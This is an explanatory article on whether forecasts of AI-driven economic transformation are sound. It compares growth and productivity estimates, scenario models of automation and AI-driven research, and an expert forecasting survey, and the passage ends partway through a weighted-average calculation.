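# Are forecasts of AI-driven economic transformation rational bets? Expert consensus, investor anxiety and calibration

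## What a forecast of transformative economic change claims

Economists' estimates of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect growth differ by orders of magnitude. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and Anton Korinek's model of an economy in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year.

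The two economists were answering different questions, though. Acemoglu estimated the effect of the adoption he considers realistic in the near term. Korinek worked out what might follow in a world that already has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most jobs, especially white-collar ones, better than the great majority of workers. Much of the public argument relies on comparing forecasts that differ in this way.

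Transformative economic change means a lasting break from past growth rates or patterns of work, rather than a modest gain on the existing trend. Industrialisation is the usual comparison. Whether a forecaster is predicting such a change depends on what they measured, over what period, and under what assumptions.

### What forecasters measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services a country produces in a given period. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation, and "growth" nearly always means growth in real GDP.

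One quarter of strong growth is poor evidence of a break with the past. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports annualized growth of 4.3% for July to September 2026, up from 2.2% in the quarter before. This means the economy grew by about 1.1% in those three months and would grow by 4.3% if it kept up that pace for a year. The bureau's first estimate of the annualized rate, a month earlier, was 3.4%.

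Longer forecasts use an average over several years. Karger and colleagues, who surveyed economists, AI specialists, practised forecasters and the public, asked for the annualised change between the beginning of 2025 and the beginning of 2030. That is the constant yearly rate that would carry output from one level to the other:

(real GDP in 2030 ÷ real GDP in 2025)^(1/5) − 1

Growth of 2.5% one year and 2.9% the next compounds to 5.47% over both years, or 2.70% annualised. The survey's baseline is US growth of about 2.4% a year over 2021–2025. The average since 1947 is 3.1%, according to *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser.

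Output can rise because people work more, because they have more machines, or because the same people and machines produce more. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, is meant to capture only the last of these, and it is economists' usual measure of technological gain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports that the output of US private business outside farming rose 2.6% in 2025, while combined inputs rose 1.7% and TFP rose 0.8% (the figures are rounded). Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rose 2.2% that year, in part because each worker had more capital to work with.

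Labour productivity can grow quickly while total factor productivity (TFP) barely grows. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Federal Reserve series that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. TFP measured this way grew 0.07% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew about 2.5%. Whether the data appear to show an AI boom can therefore depend on which measure is quoted.

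A gain in TFP can raise GDP by a larger percentage, because better technology makes it worth adding capital too. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, work through a mild case in which AI leaves TFP 0.7% higher in 2030 than it would otherwise have been, and GDP 1.6% higher.

Karger and colleagues measure work mainly by the labour force participation rate, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are actively looking for one. It excludes active-duty soldiers and residents of institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. The US rate was 62.6% at the start of 2025. It covers about 270 million Americans, so each percentage point is about 2.7 million people. When a worker gives up looking for a job, participation falls, but the unemployment rate no longer counts that worker as unemployed. Participation also falls as a population ages,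 so AI is not necessarily the cause of a decline.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, which in AI means mostly data centres and chips. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, reports expected capex of more than $720 billion in 2026 for Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta combined, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. Capex counts towards GDP as investment, but statisticians subtract imports, and Econbrowser notes that much of the AI spending went on imported goods, so the net contribution was smaller than the totals suggest.

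### Growth rates and doubling times

Growth rates that sound close together can lead to very different places, because each year's growth builds on the last. Output growing at a rate *g* doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years. (Dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same answer at low rates.)

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 10 years, from 100 | Output after 25 years, from 100 |
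|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 | 128 | 185 |
| 3.5% | 20 | 141 | 236 |
| 15% | 5 | 405 | 3,292 |

One extra percentage point of annual growth makes a large difference over decades. Karger and colleagues compare two paths close to the top two rows and find that the faster one leaves US output 25% larger in 2050, roughly the difference between 2016 and today. But 3.5% growth would not be strange, since US growth averaged 4.06% from 1951 to 1973. The population was growing faster then, so the same rate today would mean faster gains per person. A forecast of decades of 3.5% growth is a forecast of something like a return of the postwar boom.

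At the 15% annual growth in the bottom row, an economy would be twelve times as large after 18 years. Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario has US growth reaching 15.4% in 2030, which they compare with a century in which American incomes per person doubled about every 35 years. At the low end, if Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points were added directly to GDP growth of 2.5%, output would double about nine months sooner.

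There is no agreed threshold between modest and transformative economic change, and growth is not the only possible measure. If a large share of adults stopped working while the economy grew at an ordinary pace, that would also be transformative.

### A higher level or a faster rate

Suppose a new technology raises an economy's growth from its usual 2% a year to 3% for ten years, leaving the economy 10% larger than it would have been. If growth then returns to 2%, the economy stays 10% ahead, and the technology has raised the *level* of output once. If growth stays at 3%, the technology has raised the *rate* of growth, and the lead widens to 34% by year thirty and 63% by year fifty. Nobody could tell from the first decade's growth figures alone which of these was happening.

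In the mild scenario from Korinek and colleagues, AI raises the level of GDP by 1.6%, which they describe as an extra ten months of ordinary growth accumulated over four years. In their extreme scenario, GDP is 32% above its path without AI by 2030, when their model ends. They say GDP would double every five years only if growth then stayed at its 2030 rate.

Mixing up the two kinds of number makes published estimates look closer together than they are, or even reverses their order. An analysis with the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting tool from the University of Pennsylvania, projects that AI will raise output by 1.5% by 2035. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in the countries most exposed to it. The Penn Wharton figure is a total, while the OECD's figures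 are yearly and compound to between about 4% and 14% over ten years, so even the lowest OECD estimate is the larger one.

### Forecasts, scenarios and bets

A forecast comes with a probability. "There is a 10% chance that US growth averages more than 5% between 2025 and 2030" is a forecast, and in 2030 anyone can check what happened. A scenario describes one possible future without saying how likely it is. Korinek and colleagues say explicitly that they attach no probabilities to their three scenarios, so it is a mistake to report their 15.4% as a prediction.

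A conditional forecast gives the likely result if a stated scenario comes true. Karger and colleagues asked for several, including one for a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses humans in most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, automated researchers do years of work in months or days, and a robot can fix the plumbing in an unfamiliar house. They also asked for unconditional forecasts, which take everything into account, including doubt about whether AI will get that far.

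Simple arithmetic connects the two. Imagine a forecaster who gives slow AI progress a 40% chance, moderate progress 45% and rapid progress 15%, and who expects growth of 2% in the slow case, 2.5% in the moderate case and 4% in the rapid one. Weighting each rate by its probability gives an average of

0.40 × 2% + 0.45 × 2.5% + 0.15 × 4% ≈ 2.5%

A forecaster can predict 2.5% unconditionally and 4% if AI advances rapidly without contradicting themselves. Karger and colleagues checked their respondents' answers for this kind of coherence. They dropped a respondent's answers to a question if the unconditional forecast fell outside the range of the conditional ones and the respondent did not revise it.

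If the same forecaster expects 15% growth in the rapid case instead of 4%, the weighted average rises to 4.2%, but the median stays at 2.5%, the growth rate in the moderate case. The median, or 50th percentile, is the value that the forecaster thinks growth is equally likely to be above or below. The 90th percentile, which the forecaster thinks growth has only a 10% chance of exceeding, rises from 4% to 15%. So a reader who sees only a median near the historical trend can't tell whether the forecaster considers upheaval a serious possibility.

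Surveys also take a median across respondents. The 90th percentile that Karger and colleagues report for economists is the weighted median of the economists' individual 90th percentiles. They also averaged full probability distributions across forecasters, which captures disagreement between forecasters as well as each forecaster's own uncertainty.

One of their groups consists of superforecasters, people with a verified record of unusually accurate forecasts. Most qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Others qualified through strong results on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Both competitions dealt with geopolitics, so superforecasters did not earn the title by forecasting economic growth decades ahead.

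A bet is an action, and it is rational when its expected benefit exceeds its cost given the evidence, whether or not the event is likely. A homeowner who thinks a fire very unlikely can still sensibly buy insurance, and an investor who is right about AI can still lose money on overpriced shares. The technology companies' capital spending is a bet in this sense. A company might spend that much because it expects transformative growth, but it might also do so because it fears falling behind competitors that invest.

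### The three questions inside every forecast

Even a one-line prediction about AI and the economy implies answers to three questions: how capable AI becomes, how much people and firms use it, and how that use affects output and work. Karger and colleagues treat use as part of the economic effect and ask about policy separately, but they distinguish between capability and use throughout their survey.

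Their scenarios describe only AI capabilities. They count an AI system as capable of a task only if it does the task about as reliably as a human professional and costs no more than that professional's pay for the same amount of time. They warned respondents that regulation, social norms or the work of integrating new systems could still delay deployment. The spread of a technology into use, which economists call diffusion, has often taken decades even for very powerful inventions.

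Korinek and colleagues give each question its own input. In their mild scenario, AI can affect 20% of the economy's tasks by 2030 and is in use on 20% of those, so it is used on 4% of all tasks and makes them about 35% more productive. In the extreme scenario, the shares are 50% and 60%, so AI is used on 30% of all tasks, and productivity on them more than doubles. Because the inputs multiply, one low input holds down the total. With the extreme scenario's capability but the mild scenario's rate of use, AI would be used on only 10% of tasks, less than the 12% in their middle scenario, where AI is much less capable but more widely used.

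Employment has to be forecast separately from output, because the two can move in different directions. AI can take over a task or help a person do it faster, and automating some tasks often makes the remaining human ones more valuable. Karger and colleagues point out that standard economic models leave even the direction of the short-run effect on employment uncertain. Two forecasters could agree on AI's capabilities, its spread and the growth of GDP, and still disagree about how many people will have jobs.

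## Why capable AI might or might not speed up growth

The case for faster growth from AI assumes that AI can do a large share of paid tasks, that firms will use it for them, that cheaper tasks raise total output, and that AI that does research brings further gains. According to Karger and colleagues, nearly all economists agree that more capable AI raises productivity. The dispute is about how much and how soon, and it is easiest to follow in a calculation that puts a number on each step.

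### Multiplying tasks by savings

The best-known sceptical estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which uses Hulten's theorem, a standard way of adding up small productivity gains. Under this theorem, a cost saving on one kind of work raises the whole economy's productivity by the saving multiplied by that work's share of output. For example, if AI cuts the cost of 5% of output by 10%, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by 0.5%.

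The inputs are these:

- Tasks that AI could take over or speed up make up about 20% of the economy's work. This comes from ratings of occupational tasks that researchers made in 2023.
- Within ten years it will pay firms to use AI on about 23% of that work, a figure borrowed from a study of computer vision. That leaves 4.6% of the total.
- AI saves about 27% of the labour cost of those tasks, the average from two early experiments with chatbots. Labour is a little over half of the full cost, so the full cost falls by about 15%.

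4.6% × 15% ≈ 0.7%

This is the gain in TFP over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu argues that even this may be too high. The experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, such as routine writing and customer support, where it is fairly clear what a good answer looks like. Much of the remaining work, such as deciding how to treat a patient with several illnesses, depends on context and has no clear measure of success. Allowing for smaller savings on such tasks, he estimates a ten-year gain of a little over 0.5%.

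The same method can produce larger estimates. Karger and colleagues cite Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who also started from ratings of what GPT-4-era systems could do and estimated 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points of TFP growth a year, depending on how much of the work firms could profitably automate. Even the low end is about seven times Acemoglu's figure.

One can also replace the inputs one at a time with those that Korinek and colleagues assume for 2030 in their extreme scenario. If AI can affect 50% of tasks instead of 20%, the gain rises from 0.7% to about 1.7%. If firms also use it on 60% of those tasks instead of 23%, the gain rises to a little over 4%. If the saving on each task doubles as well, to about 55%, the gain reaches about 9%. Together, the three changes raise the sceptical estimate more than tenfold, though no single one turns it into a forecast of transformation.

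### How much of the work AI can do

The AI systems of 2026 have changed the first input most clearly. Korinek and colleagues base their estimate on records of what people use Claude for at work, rather than on ratings of what a model might do. They count only tasks with significant use, and they give half weight to use that merely assists a worker. By late 2025 their estimate had already reached 14% of the economy's tasks. A forecast that AI will be able to affect only 20% of tasks by the mid-2030s now looks low.

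The saving per task is less certain. Korinek and colleagues draw on trials and firms at the frontier to put the current productivity gain at the equivalent of cutting a task's cost by roughly 26% to 36%, close to the 27% in Acemoglu's calculation. An estimate based on Claude conversations implies that the tasks take about 80% less time. Korinek and colleagues use a much lower figure because they want the net gain after counting all the work, including checking a fast draft and fitting it into a larger job.

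A stronger objection is that much paid work is physical. Management, professional, sales and office occupations employ 62% of American workers. Observed AI use covers 22% of tasks in those occupations and about 1% in all others. An AI system that could do every cognitive task but could not lay a pipe or lift a patient would leave more than a third of employment largely unaffected.

People usually reply that robots will follow, perhaps quickly once AI can control and help design them. They may be right, but that is a separate forecast. Korinek and colleagues leave rapid progress in robotics out of their model and stop at 2030 largely for that reason. The arguments for 30% annual growth depend on machines being able to do most physical work too, or at least on the economy being able to grow very fast while people do it.

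### How fast firms take it up

American cities had power stations in the 1880s, but factories didn't get most of the benefit until the 1920s, after owners rebuilt them around many small electric motors instead of one central steam engine. The economist Paul David made this the standard example of slow diffusion in 1990. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn later studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

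AI may spread slowly because firms again have to reorganise to use it. A hospital can buy an AI system in a week, but it may need years to settle who checks the output, who is liable for mistakes, how the system gets access to records, and which jobs change. Until then, staff use AI for only a few peripheral tasks. In late 2025, the 18% of US firms that used AI employed 32% of workers, but they used it on few tasks and only some of the time. Korinek and colleagues allow for this limited use by assuming that in mid-2026 AI was in use on 10% of the work it could affect. Since 14% of tasks are within its reach, that is 1.4% of all tasks.

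AI could spread faster than electricity did because it reaches people through computers and phones they already have. Comin and Hobijn also found that newer technologies spread faster than older ones. According to Korinek and colleagues, even the 60% rate of use in the extreme scenario is below the recent pace at which people took up leading language models. But trying a chatbot is much easier than redesigning a firm around AI, so rapid uptake of chatbots is weak evidence that firms will reorganise quickly. A better argument is that sufficiently capable AI could do some of the reorganising itself, which an electric motor could not. Nobody has yet measured how much this helps.

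Governments could also deliberately slow AI-driven growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, review the arguments for and against world output growing by more than 30% a year, which they call explosive growth. They say regulators could restrict very large training runs, require human supervision in courts and hospitals, or limit the data that developers may use. But they think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth altogether, because a country that restricted AI would give up enormous wealth and perhaps military power, while better algorithms and cheaper chips would make the rules harder to enforce each year. They cite England, which from the 1780s banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and by the 1840s the government had abandoned the bans.

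The English example is good evidence that one country can't stop a valuable technology from spreading abroad, but weaker evidence that every country will let the technology into every occupation. England was trying to keep a technology from foreigners who wanted it. By contrast, doctors and many patients may favour a rule that a doctor must sign every prescription, and rules of that sort last for generations.

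Slow diffusion spreads the same eventual gain over more years, which can turn a boom into a rise in growth that hardly anyone notices. An 8.3% gain in GDP, the middle case in the scenarios below, adds about two percentage points to annual growth if it arrives over four years and 0.4 points if it takes twenty.

### Why cheap tasks run into bottlenecks

Suppose a surveyor takes an hour to inspect a building and another hour to write the report. In an eight-hour day, the surveyor finishes four jobs. If AI makes report writing ten times as fast, each job takes 1.1 hours and the surveyor finishes 7.3. If AI writes the reports instantly, the surveyor finishes eight. Further progress in report writing can't raise that number, because inspections now take up the whole day.

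The two tasks complement each other, so more of one is worth little without more of the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the tasks have to go together in fixed proportions, as in the example. At 0.5, there is some room to adjust, and the surveyor might write fuller reports to make up for shorter inspections. When one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the other, people use only about 5% more of it, so they spend less on it in total.

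The table shows the surveyor's output as a multiple of what it was before AI. In the right-hand column, output is proportional to 1 ÷ (1/*x* + 1/*y*), where *x* and *y* are the amounts of inspecting and writing. The surveyor divides the day between the two tasks to maximize output.

| Speed of report writing | Fixed proportions | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as fast | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 100 times as fast | 2.0 | 3.3 |
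| Instant | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The gain here has a ceiling, however good the AI becomes, and the automated task shrinks as a share of the work. With an elasticity of 0.5 and writing ten times as fast, the surveyor spends 24% of the day writing instead of 50%, so the next improvement in AI applies to a smaller part of the job. This is why multiplying with fixed shares, as the sceptical estimate does, gives the wrong answer for large changes. For a tenfold improvement in half the work, it would give 3.2 times the output instead of 2.3.

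The parts of an economy that improve quickly become cheap, and spending moves to the parts that improve slowly. This is called the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol. In a model by Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, an economy can automate nearly everything and still grow at an ordinary pace, because the few remaining tasks limit its growth.

So far this sounds like an argument for the sceptics. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same mathematics to argue the opposite. Let *f* be the share of tasks that AI cannot do, and suppose that AI supplies as much of everything else as anyone could want. If people move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of

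(1/*f*)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. When half the tasks remain and σ is 0.5, output is four times as large, as in the last row of the table. When a tenth remain, output is a hundred times as large. Even with fixed proportions it would be ten times as large, since the whole workforce would now be doing a tenth of the tasks. A bottleneck sets a limit, but the limit can be very far away.

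Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the formula is generous to AI in some ways. AI will not supply unlimited amounts of anything. If it could provide only nine times the current human input on each task, full automation would raise output only tenfold. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the US labour force. Nobody has a good estimate of *f*, and they see no reason within this argument why it should be below 25%. The gain may also arrive slowly. A hundredfold rise in output spread evenly over more than about 17 years would keep annual growth below 30%.

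The formula also assumes that workers can change occupations. In the 2010s, about one in seven unemployed people who found work moved between cognitive and non-cognitive occupations, in either direction. If an economy needs millions of office workers to become nurses and electricians, that shift will happen more slowly than software improves.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues build most of these considerations into one model. Their paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, though the views are the researchers' own. In the model, output comes from many small tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, and either a worker or a machine can do each task. AI affects only cognitive work. It can make a worker faster or do the task itself, and some displaced workers have to look for a job in another occupation.

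The first-order gain in productivity is again a multiplication:

gain in TFP ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks AI can affect × rate of use × gain per task

For the middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2%, close to the exact answer of 2.9%. The last input is a logarithm, equivalent to making each task about 57% more productive. The bottleneck effect is still small because only 12% of tasks are done with AI.

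| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Rate of use on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that replaces the worker on the task | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
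| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The modest scenario uses nearly the same assumptions as the sceptical calculation. It assumes that AI could be applied to a fifth of tasks and is used for about a fifth of those, with a cost saving of about 26%. It reaches the same 0.7% gain in TFP, but by 2030 instead of over ten years. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so the middle column is not a best guess.

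GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP because firms that hand tasks to AI need data centres and chips instead of staff. The size of the GDP gain depends on how much capital investors add when returns rise. In the central version, the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in what its owners can charge for its use. If it grew by only 1%, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario would be 21% instead of 32%, and the average wage would be 9% lower than without AI instead of 10% higher. If capital were available without limit at today's return, the GDP gain would be 43%.

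Wide use of AI therefore need not mean a large gain for most people. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo coined the term "so-so technologies" for machines that replace workers but do the job only a little more cheaply. Korinek and colleagues construct an example in which AI spreads as in the substantial scenario but replaces workers as aggressively as in the extreme one, and new capital is slow to arrive. GDP is 7.2% higher in 2030, but total labour income is lower by an amount equal to 4.3% of what GDP would have been without AI.

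The scenarios stay close together until about the end of 2027. All three start from the same mid-2026 readings, which imply, using the formula above, that AI has so far raised TFP by 0.25% to 0.4%. That is about half of what Acemoglu's calculation allows for a whole decade, but too small to distinguish from the ordinary noise in productivity statistics.

### Building workers instead of hiring them

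In all three scenarios, the scarcity of people limits growth. The argument for explosive growth drops that assumption. A country cannot double its human workforce in a year, but if AI could do everything a worker does, the country could build AI workers as it builds machines, and use what they produce to build still more.

Erdil and Besiroglu show how far this goes without any new inventions. In their model, output depends on labour and capital, doubling both doubles output, and the economy invests a fixed fraction of its output in more of each. Growth stays above 30% a year if building a machine that replaces one worker costs less than

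$150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

where *s* is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. At a saving rate of 20%, which is ordinary for a rich country, the limit is about $15,000.

To estimate the actual cost, they assume that AI software becomes as efficient as the human brain. One estimate of the brain's computation is 10^15 operations a second. Hardware with that much computing power cost about $15,000 in 2023, almost exactly the limit. With a higher estimate of 10^16 operations, the cost is $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years. At that rate, the higher cost would fall to $15,000 in a little over eight years.

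That calculation is too uncertain to rely on heavily. The two estimates of the brain's computing differ by a factor of ten, AI software may need far more or far less computation than a brain, and the cost excludes robot bodies. Industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost around $100,000 each. Demand on that scale would also push up the price of chips and electricity. Still, if machines can replace workers completely, the limit on growth is the cost of the machines rather than the number of people. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews growth theory for this case and reaches a similar conclusion, that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would be enough for a dramatic change even if humans still did the research.

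A subtler objection is that a billion AI workers might produce much more of the same things, while higher incomes for people depend on better things. A country with twice as many people likewise produces about twice as much, but nobody in it is richer. Erdil and Besiroglu accept part of this, and think explosive growth would be much harder if AI could not speed up research. But they argue that most people could consume far more without any invention. If everyone in a country lived as its wealthiest residents do now, its GDP would be many times larger.

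### When AI does the research

Automating tasks produces a one-time gain, however large. For growth to stay high, technology has to keep improving, so the premise about research is the most contested of the four.

Many economists think that each improvement in technology takes more research than the one before, because the easy discoveries are made first. Steady progress therefore requires a growing number of researchers. In semi-endogenous growth models, which are built on this idea, population growth limits the economy's long-run growth because people are the only source of researchers. AI that could do research would remove this limit.

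Erdil and Besiroglu derive a condition for what happens next. Write output as

*Y* = *A* × *K*^β

where *A* is technology and *K* is everything that investment can build, including AI workers. The exponent β measures how strongly output responds to more capital: if *K* rises by 10%, output rises by about β times 10%. A second number, *r*, does the same for research. If research effort rises by 10% and stays there, technology eventually rises by about *r* times 10%. Growth speeds up without limit if

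*r* + β > 1

because then a 10% increase in both capital and research raises output by more than 10%, which pays for a larger increase in the next round. If the sum is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the process dies away.

The best-known estimate of *r* for the US economy, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is about 0.32, so β has to exceed about 0.68 for growth to become explosive. Capital's share of income, a rough guide to β, is about 0.4 today and reaches 0.55 in the extreme scenario for 2030. If machines could do all work, β would be close to 1. By this rough test, explosive growth begins somewhere between the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues consider and full automation.

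The same test helps explain why Korinek and colleagues find so little gain from automated research. They also use estimates from Bloom and colleagues, and arrive at a similar value of about 0.35. In their model, research receives a roughly constant share of GDP, so research effort can rise only as much as GDP does. If AI makes GDP 5% larger, research effort is also 5% larger, and technology that was improving by 1% a year improves by at most 1.05% a year. In the extreme scenario, research effort rises by about a third, which would eventually make the stock of ideas 10% larger. But that takes decades, and by 2030 the stock is only 0.6% larger.

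Korinek and colleagues also assume that new ideas make people more productive but do not automate anything, so any progress AI makes in improving AI has to be included in the model's inputs, as a faster rise in the gain per task. They say that this omits important feedback and call their result a likely lower bound. The result shows that the ordinary route, in which a richer economy does more research, is slow, but it isn't evidence that automated research doesn't matter.

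*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the feedback that the scenarios leave out. Anton Korinek is an author of both papers, so their different results reflect different assumptions more than rival opinions. In one feedback loop, research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better AI software helps chip designers, better chips help software researchers, and both make it easier to automate further work. In a second loop, higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

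In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. Within six years, the model reaches a singularity, the point at which output becomes infinite. No real economy can do that, so the sensible reading is that growth would accelerate until it hit a limit the model leaves out, such as energy, land or the time it takes to build a factory.

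Sceptics can answer that research has bottlenecks of its own. A drug trial takes years however clever the researcher is, and AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as ideas to test. Davidson and colleagues reply that their result holds despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. As in the surveyor's case, a bottleneck matters less if AI soon takes over the slow task as well. The dispute is over whether automation will advance that fast, which a model can't settle.

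*When AI Builds AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two views of the use of AI in AI research. Some observers see the beginning of the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1964, in which machines design ever better machines. Others compare it to the move from paper to spreadsheets, which helped people do their work but left them to decide what to do. Both groups would expect AI to write a growing share of the code, so present-day evidence of that kind fits either view. They disagree about whether AI will also take over the researchers' role once people become the slow part of the process.

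### Where optimists and sceptics part

The optimistic work described here accounts for bottlenecks and accepts that ideas are getting harder to find. The hundredfold gain that Erdil and Besiroglu calculate and the 1.6% gain in the modest scenario are both calculated with an elasticity of 0.5, and both papers rely on Bloom and colleagues for the difficulty of research. The papers differ in their other assumptions.

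| Assumption | Acemoglu | Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Erdil and Besiroglu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Ten years | To 2030 | To 2100 |
| Tasks done with AI | About 5% | 30% | 90% or more |
| Physical work | Mostly out of reach | Out of reach | Within reach |
| Supply of labour | Limited by the number of people | Limited by the number of people | Grows with investment |
| Effect of AI on research | Left out | A larger budget, with no feedback into automation | AI does the research |

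The share of tasks done with AI matters most. The formula that gave a hundredfold rise in output with 90% of tasks automated gives a doubling with 30%. Economists who agree on everything else but disagree about that share can therefore make output forecasts that differ by a factor of fifty.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even by the end of this century. They warn against high confidence in that number because it depends on applying growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. Because the estimate covers the rest of the century, a person could accept it and still expect the next ten years to look much as Acemoglu describes.

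Both sides also have more to explain. Sceptics who accept that affordable machines will one day do nearly every job, including physical work and research, have to say what would then limit growth. Regulation might, or a shortage of energy, or a strong preference for goods and services from other people, but sceptics have to quantify these limits just as optimists have to quantify their claims. Optimists who expect explosive growth soon have to explain how, and how quickly, the share of tasks done with AI will rise from the 1.4% that Korinek and colleagues assume for mid-2026 to more than half.

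## What experts expect and how much their agreement proves

On average, the people Karger and colleagues surveyed think AI will probably improve a great deal by 2030, but most expect the economy to grow at close to its usual rate. How much their agreement counts as evidence depends on how they reached it.

### Who took part

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and score predictions, ran the survey with economists from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities between October 2025 and February 2026. They invited 4,866 experts. Of these, 147 finished the survey, which took about eight hours, and 121 remained after a check of their credentials:

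- 69 economists, of whom 43 work on growth and technology and 24 on AI. The other two came from a list of well-known economists that included every Nobel laureate in the field.
- 27 researchers and engineers at companies that build or apply the most advanced AI models.
- 25 AI policy researchers at American think tanks.

FRI also recruited 38 of the 54 superforecasters it approached and 401 members of the American public. Experts earned $100 an hour and superforecasters $60, while members of the public got a flat $30, later raised to $40. FRI also offered experts and superforecasters $500 prizes for the best written reasoning rather than for accuracy, because nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050.

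Respondents estimated the probability of three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student, and load a dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost any programming job of up to five days and drive a taxi anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

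### What each group forecast

The table combines the industry and policy groups as "AI experts". The scenario probabilities are averages, and everything else is a median.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of slow progress | 38.6% | 38.1% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Chance of moderate progress | 47.4% | 45.9% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Chance of rapid progress | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |
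| GDP growth per year, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| GDP growth per year, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

The economists' 2.5% growth forecast is higher than most institutional forecasts. Karger and colleagues compared it with nine forecasts for the late 2020s from government agencies, banks and other institutions. Eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the White House budget office's was 2.8%. For the late 2040s, the two available forecasts were 1.3% and 1.6%. So the economists expect growth to hold steady while official forecasters expect it to slow, and AI is presumably part of the reason for the difference.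 The economists' TFP forecasts imply a boost from AI about half the size of the late-1990s computer boom by 2030, and about equal to it by 2050.

The rapid scenario would change work more than growth. Labor force participation would fall from about 62% to 55%. Karger and colleagues compare that 55% with the 59.2% that economists forecast if progress is slow, and attribute the difference, roughly 10 million workers, to AI. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of national wealth, a share last seen in 1939. But no group's median growth forecast was close to the 30% a year that some economists have discussed.

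The economists expect machines that outperform people at most tasks to add only about a percentage point to growth. The reason they gave most often was that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned trade wars, ageing, falling immigration, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. They expect AI use to grow slowly as well. In 2024 people used generative AI for about 3% of American working hours, and the median economist expects that share to reach 10% by 2030, or only 24% even if progress is rapid.

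Economists and the public made similar forecasts but preferred different policies. A job guarantee had the support of 57% of the public and 14% of economists, while 72% of economists favoured retraining for displaced workers.

### How a 14% chance of a boom fits with 2.5% growth

The economists' forecasts for the late 2040s were 2.0% growth after slow progress, 2.8% after moderate progress and 3.5% after rapid progress. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives

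0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.8% + 0.140 × 3.5% ≈ 2.6%

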